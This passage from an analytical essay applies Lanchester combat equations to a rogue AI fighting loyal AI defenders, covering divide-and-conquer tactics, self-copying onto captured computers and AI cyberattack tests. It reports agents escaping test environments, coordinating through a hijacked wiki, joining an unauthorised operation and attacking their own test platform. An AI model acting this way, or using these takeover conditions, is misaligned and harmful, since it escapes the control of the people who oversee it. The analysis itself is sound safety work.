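In that case, the outcome depends on how fast ability grows. If the kill rate of the best AI doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times its opponents' kill rate and a strength edge of about 1.2, the square root of that ratio. This is less than even the lowest value of the defender's multiplier, so the leader would need more systems than its opponents. If the kill rate doubles every month, the same lead multiplies it by 64 and gives a strength edge of 8. With m at 1.5, the leader could then be outnumbered 5.3 to one. A three-month lead would lower this to 1.9 to one.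 Kokotajlo and Davidson could therefore agree about the length of the lead and still disagree about who would win.

### Beating the defenders one group at a time

All of this assumes that the defenders fight together. In MacKay's example, a force beats half as many opponents who are each three times as effective. If the smaller side can fight the two halves of the larger force one at a time, it wins instead and keeps nearly 60% of its units. In general, splitting a force into n equal parts divides its fighting strength by n under the square law.

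The same reasoning gives a formula for the rogue AI. Let A be the number of attackers and D the total number of defenders, in n equal groups. Assume that attackers and defenders are equally capable apart from the advantage of defending. Under the square law, a strength multiplier of m means that the defenders' kill rate is m² times the attackers'. Destroying one group of D/n defenders therefore lowers A² by

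m² × (D/n)²

Destroying all n groups lowers it by n times as much, which is m²D²/n. The attackers break even when this uses up the whole of A², so

A/D = m ÷ √n

Suppose that 900 attackers face 900 defenders in nine groups of 100, and m is 3. The attackers lose 51 systems against the first group, and more against each later group as their own numbers fall. After eight groups, 300 attackers are left. They meet the last 100 defenders at exactly 3:1, and both sides are destroyed. If the 900 defenders had fought together, they would have destroyed all the attackers and lost only 51 systems themselves.

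This table gives the break-even force ratio for other values, with the attackers first:

| Defender's multiplier | All together | 10 groups in turn | 100 groups in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3:1 | 0.41:1 (outnumbered 2.4 to 1) | 0.13:1 (outnumbered 7.7 to 1) |
| 1.5 | 1.5:1 | 0.47:1 (outnumbered 2.1 to 1) | 0.15:1 (outnumbered 6.7 to 1) |
| 2.4 | 2.4:1 | 0.76:1 (outnumbered 1.3 to 1) | 0.24:1 (outnumbered 4.2 to 1) |
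| 3 | 3:1 | 0.95:1 (outnumbered 1.05 to 1) | 0.30:1 (outnumbered 3.3 to 1) |

The break-even ratio depends most on whether the defenders fight together. Splitting them from one group into a hundred changes the ratio tenfold, while moving from the lowest multiplier to the highest changes it by a factor of 2.3. Splitting the defenders also lowers the kill-rate edge an attacker needs. With a defensive multiplier of 1.5, an attacker outnumbered ten to one needs an edge of 225 against a united defence, but only 2.25 if it can fight the defenders as a hundred separate groups.

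These results depend heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, the attackers lose m systems for each defender they destroy, whether or not the defenders fight together, so the break-even ratio stays at 3:1 for a multiplier of 3. Osipov's power of 3/2, which lies between the two laws, would allow an attacker to be outnumbered about 1.5 to one by a hundred separate groups, instead of 3.3 to one. Under Hartley's exponents, the defenders would do better by fighting separately. Since the battle records don't settle which law to use, the right-hand column is closer to an upper limit for an equally capable attacker than to a forecast.

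The table also assumes that the surviving groups learn nothing from what happened to the others. Davis's calculation for a front had a similar weakness until the defender moved troops to the threatened sectors. Here is how the break-even ratio changes if the remaining groups join forces partway through, with a hundred groups and a multiplier of 3:

| Groups destroyed before the rest unite | Break-even force ratio |
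|---|---|
| None | 3:1 |
| 10 | 2.7:1 |
| 50 | 1.5:1 |
| 90 | 0.41:1 |
| They never unite | 0.30:1 |

Even if the rogue destroys half the groups before the others react, it still needs one and a half times the defenders' original numbers. To win while badly outnumbered, it has to destroy nearly all the groups before they unite. A secret or very fast attack might do that, and so might one that each group thinks is somebody else's problem.

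Buterin's preference for local defences looks risky in this light, because it divides the defenders into many separate groups. But a rogue that subverts a single command gains or disables the whole defence at once, a risk that the equations leave out. Buterin's plan makes the most sense if the local systems help one another when one is attacked but are independent enough that nobody can capture them all together. He would also rather make every potential victim harder to hurt than rely on hunting down attackers, because this protects a group even when help is late. Kokotajlo doubts that this is always feasible, and gives the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour.

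### How many systems would have to turn?

If both sides have equal ability and the defenders are united, the same arithmetic supports Altman's side of the argument. The rogue loses even if it has as many systems as all the defenders combined. At a multiplier of 1.5, 900 defenders can destroy 900 attackers and have about 670 systems left. If only 100 of 1,000 systems are rogue, the other 900 destroy them and lose two or three.

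Since every system is either rogue or loyal in this example, the break-even ratio gives the share of all systems that would have to go rogue. Against a united defence, the rogue side needs 57% of them to break even if the multiplier is 1.3, and 75% if it is 3. If it can fight the loyal systems as a hundred separate groups, the shares fall to 12% and 23%.

But systems can also stand aside, as an AI that is busy designing bridges or answering customers does unless someone can redirect it in time. With a multiplier of 1.5, 100 rogue systems can beat up to 66 defenders, so they win if at least 834 of the other 900 do nothing. Changing sides has a larger effect than standing aside, because it weakens one force and strengthens the other. If 500 of the 900 joined the rogue, it would have 600 systems against 400, and the two sides would be evenly matched.

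Demski's point about similar training matters most here. Suppose that each of the 1,000 systems has a 10% chance of being rogue. If the chances are independent, there will nearly always be between 70 and 130 rogue systems, and the loyal ones will outnumber them by at least six to one. If instead the systems either all share a flaw or all lack it, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are rogue and a 90% chance that none are. The average number of rogue systems is 100 in both cases, but in the second case, whenever there are rogue systems, there are no loyal ones to stop them.

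## Do the assumptions behind that calculation hold for AI systems?

Several of the assumptions fail for AI systems, and the errors do not all favour the same side. A rogue AI that had escaped from its developer would probably have far fewer copies than its opponents, and in some tests AI defenders have completely stopped an equally capable AI attacker. But an AI attacking a computer network can fail without losing any of its own systems and can gain more by succeeding, and Lanchester's equations allow for neither possibility.

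### What should one count?

Armies have trouble deciding what to count as strength, and AI makes this harder because the same computers can run many copies slowly or a few copies fast. Suppose a rogue AI can run either ten copies at normal speed or one copy at ten times that speed. Under the linear law, both options have a fighting strength of 10. Under the square law, the ten copies have a strength of 10², or 100, while the single copy, with ten times the kill rate, has a strength of only 10. Both options use the same hardware and do the same total amount of thinking, so the square law probably exaggerates the value of copies, although ten copies might be stronger if they had to be in ten places at once.

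Losses also work differently for AI systems, because anyone who still has the files that make up a system can start another copy. A side suffers a lasting loss only when it loses computers, or the money and access it needs to use them. Computing power is therefore probably the best single unit for measuring a side's strength, although it leaves out the systems' ability.

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied how far a rogue AI could multiply. In a post that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR found no decisive barrier to an AI population equivalent to thousands or millions of people. It had expected money to be an obstacle, but calculated that a 5% share of one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

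Karnofsky estimated that a leading developer could run several hundred million copies, so even a million rogue copies would be few by comparison. If a million rogue copies faced 300 million united defenders with a strength multiplier of 1.5, the rogue copies would need a kill-rate edge of about 200,000 under the square law, or 450 under the linear law. This probably overstates the defence, because most of the developer's copies would be doing ordinary work. It also assumes that the rogue starts outside its developer's computers. If it took control of them, it could begin with several hundred million copies.

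According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI system would have to obtain its own files, run them on new computers, pay for more computing power, and keep its access while evading human control to multiply without human help. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a 2026 test in which AI models, following instructions, copied themselves to another server. An outside expert quoted there knew of no such case except in tests. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and into other people's computers, but that a full escape was still hypothetical.

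If a rogue could copy itself onto the computers it captured, its numbers could rise as it fought. Suppose 501 attackers face separate groups of 100 defenders, with a strength multiplier of 3. Under the square law, the attackers beat two groups and lose to the third. If they can run copies of themselves on each beaten group's hardware, they lose just under 100 systems to the first group and gain 100, so they can beat any number of groups. With a multiplier of 1.5, 163 attackers would be enough. The rogue could then win however badly it was outnumbered overall, as long as it was strong enough to beat each group and the groups never united.

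### How large are the gaps in ability?

The earlier figures for a six-month lead used invented rates of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take. Its previous estimate was a doubling every eight months, and newer models have exceeded even the faster trend.

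If a system's kill rate grew at the same pace, a six-month lead would multiply that rate by 2.4 and give the leader a strength edge of about 1.6. With a multiplier of 1.5, the leader could break even against a united defence of about its own size. A ten-month lead would let it break even when outnumbered 1.4 to one. But a model that can finish tasks twice as long does not necessarily disable twice as many opponents, so these figures are only a guide.

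Small differences in ability can also have large effects. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared how well two OpenAI models attacked real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category. When AISI tested whether the same two models could take over a whole simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

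A long attack turns a modest advantage into a large one because the attacker has to get many steps right. If an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack about 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 67% of the time. Lanchester's equations don't have this effect, since a soldier who is slightly worse than the enemy still inflicts casualties.

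Which side has the better models depends on where the rogue comes from. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests in 2025. AISI later found a narrower gap in cyber ability, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the most recent jumps. A rogue built on an open-weight model would probably face better systems. A rogue inside a leading company could be more capable than any model its opponents had, because companies test their strongest models before releasing them. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level could break into many well-protected critical systems without human help.

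### Does defending a computer network give an advantage?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had strengthened the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

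But Zero Energy had no active defenders. Its computers had automatic protection, but it had no security team, and no AI system responded to the attack. In military terms, AISI tested the fortifications without a garrison. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits. The network was small, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked fixes issued since September. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had turned off the models' own safeguards, which is reasonable in a test of what a rogue might do.

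The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts. An attacker that fails against a network like this one mostly loses time and money, whereas a general who fails in an assault loses soldiers.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every test. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one made by the lead researchers' company. The defender knew the layout of the network, while the attacker had to discover it. In the two larger exercises, the defender also had a 30-minute head start.

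| Simulated network | Defence | What the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 targets |
| | One machine defended | 4 of 6 |
| | All machines defended | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 targets |
| | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| | All machines defended | 0 of 30 |
| Company | None | 11 of 13 machines, in about 4 hours |
| | Same model as attacker | 6 of 13, in about 12 hours |
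| | Smaller model | 11 of 13, in under 5 hours |
| Military exercise | None | 16 machines, over several sessions |
| | Same model as attacker | 0 of 15 |
| | Smaller model | 0 of 15 |

When both sides used the same model in the larger exercises, the defender won once and the attacker won once, though the attacker took three times as long as it had unopposed. The paper's summary puts the attacker's success at 0 to 55% against defenders, but this leaves out the defences of a single machine and the smaller model's failure in the company network. The researchers ran each of the larger exercises only once with each defender, so chance could have decided the results.

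The perfect results in the 30-machine network are less impressive than they look, because the defenders made every server unreachable, which would presumably have shut out ordinary users as well as the attacker. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested how much this matters in 23 contests where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. The agents fixed weaknesses more often than they broke in, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep the service running. With so few contests, a moderate advantage for either side could still exist.

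Real defenders have the same difficulty. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that attackers can use AI more freely because they can easily tell whether an attack worked. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a mistaken repair can shut down the business they are protecting, so a person has to approve each risky action. Martin (2026) reports this argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, but also notes that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen to match.

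By November the figures were larger. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in its core in a month, and that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks, though the head of the British centre expected one within months. These figures show how fast defenders can find weaknesses, but not how many they have removed from working computers, because a fix protects only the organisations that install it.

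Together, the tests do not support any particular value for the defender's multiplier. It may be far higher than 3 when the defence covers everything and the defender can accept shutting the network down. Defending one machine among thirty gave almost no advantage. The attacker lost no systems in either case.

### Does the advantage change with scale?

In the earlier calculation, doubling both sides leaves the result unchanged, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth on both sides often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term "offence-defence balance" has several meanings, including how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does. Garfinkel and Dafoe use it to compare how effective each side's investment is.

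Their first model is an invasion. As in Davis's calculation, the defender spreads his troops evenly and the attacker concentrates at a few points. Only so many soldiers can fight usefully at one point. Suppose there are ten points with room for 1,000 attackers each, and that the attackers lose three soldiers for every defender they destroy. If the armies are equal in size, their formula gives these results:

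| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 700 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 800 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. As the armies grow, the defenders fill the front, and the attackers can no longer gather enough troops at any point to outnumber them three to one. This result depends on the limit on crowding. Without it, an attacker with 4,000 soldiers could send them all against 400 defenders and get 2,800 through.

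Software weaknesses follow a similar pattern. If a program has N weaknesses, and the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker is left with

A × (1 − D/N)

that it can use. If there are 100 weaknesses and each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9. If each finds 50, it has 25, but if each finds 90, it has 9 again. The advantage turns towards the defender once each side can find more than half.

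A record number of patches could be a good sign or a bad one, because nobody knows how many weaknesses remain. The formula also leaves out the new weaknesses that programmers add whenever they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win in the long run only if it can find most weaknesses faster than new ones appear. They add that the defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same weaknesses. Similar AI models might do that, so similarity could help the defenders even though it also makes the models more likely to share a dangerous flaw.

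Some kinds of attack may never reach the second stage. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and hits four out of five, two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Stopping them all would take so many interceptors that the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

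Later work has questioned both stages. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that growing investment helps only the defenders who make it. Leading technology companies will probably invest, but many other organisations may not, leaving their old defences to face attackers with better tools. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender who begins with an advantage can instead gradually lose it, because the attacker's AI partly undoes the defender's investment and so has more to undo as the defender spends more.

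More or better defenders may not be enough where attack is much easier than defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a fairly weak model designing a poison for which even a much better model might not easily find a cure. An attacker that wants only to destroy doesn't need to capture or hold anything, so it could do enormous harm with far smaller numbers. This applies especially in biology, where one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that attack already has the advantage.

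### Would the defenders act together?

Defenders can unite only after they notice an attack, and AI defenders have sometimes noticed quickly. In the military exercise run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The same model took about two hours to detect the attacker in the company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so a defender this fast might have had time to respond, while a human security team that noticed nothing until the next morning might not.

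Detecting an attacker is not enough if the defender then makes bad decisions. The smaller model noticed the attacker in the company network in about 20 minutes and set 66 agents to work, but they mostly did the wrong things. After four hours, one of them accidentally locked the whole defence out of its own computer. The attacker captured as many machines as it had with no defender, so the number of defenders would have been a very poor predictor of the result.

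Central control worked well in the smaller networks. One agent with access to all 30 machines stopped the attacker as completely as 30 separate agents did, and cost $1.31 instead of $63 when both defences used Claude Opus 4.6. But in the company network, the attacker won by getting into the monitoring system that the defender relied on, a small example of the danger of a single command.

Separate organisations also have to tell one another what they know, because other defenders cannot react to an incident they have not heard about. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

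Some of the systems counted as defenders might also join the attacker. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 about OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Movie We Can’t Make* (Herbst, 2026), a newsletter article, describes how 1,200 copies of one OpenAI model organised themselves during a test in July, and how one copy noted that an operation was unauthorised but joined because others were already taking part. If copies influence one another like this, a developer can't treat a thousand of them as a thousand independent guards.

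These agents had not been guarding anything, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about defenders. The tests in simulated networks suggest the opposite, since copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked against each other for hours. But the researchers had instructed both sides to do so. During development, attackers that had been blocked also went beyond their task and attacked the test platform and the defender's own machine, so the researchers had to add explicit limits to their instructions. The tests did not show whether a defender would resist a copy of itself that was pursuing a goal they shared.

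Models from different companies may not be independent either. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. This shows the same kind of failure at four companies, but the testers had asked for attacks on simulated targets, so it does not show that the models would cooperate against people. Delay would be most dangerous against a rogue AI that was gaining computers, money or ability faster than its opponents, because defenders who could beat it easily today might be too weak by the time they agreed to act.
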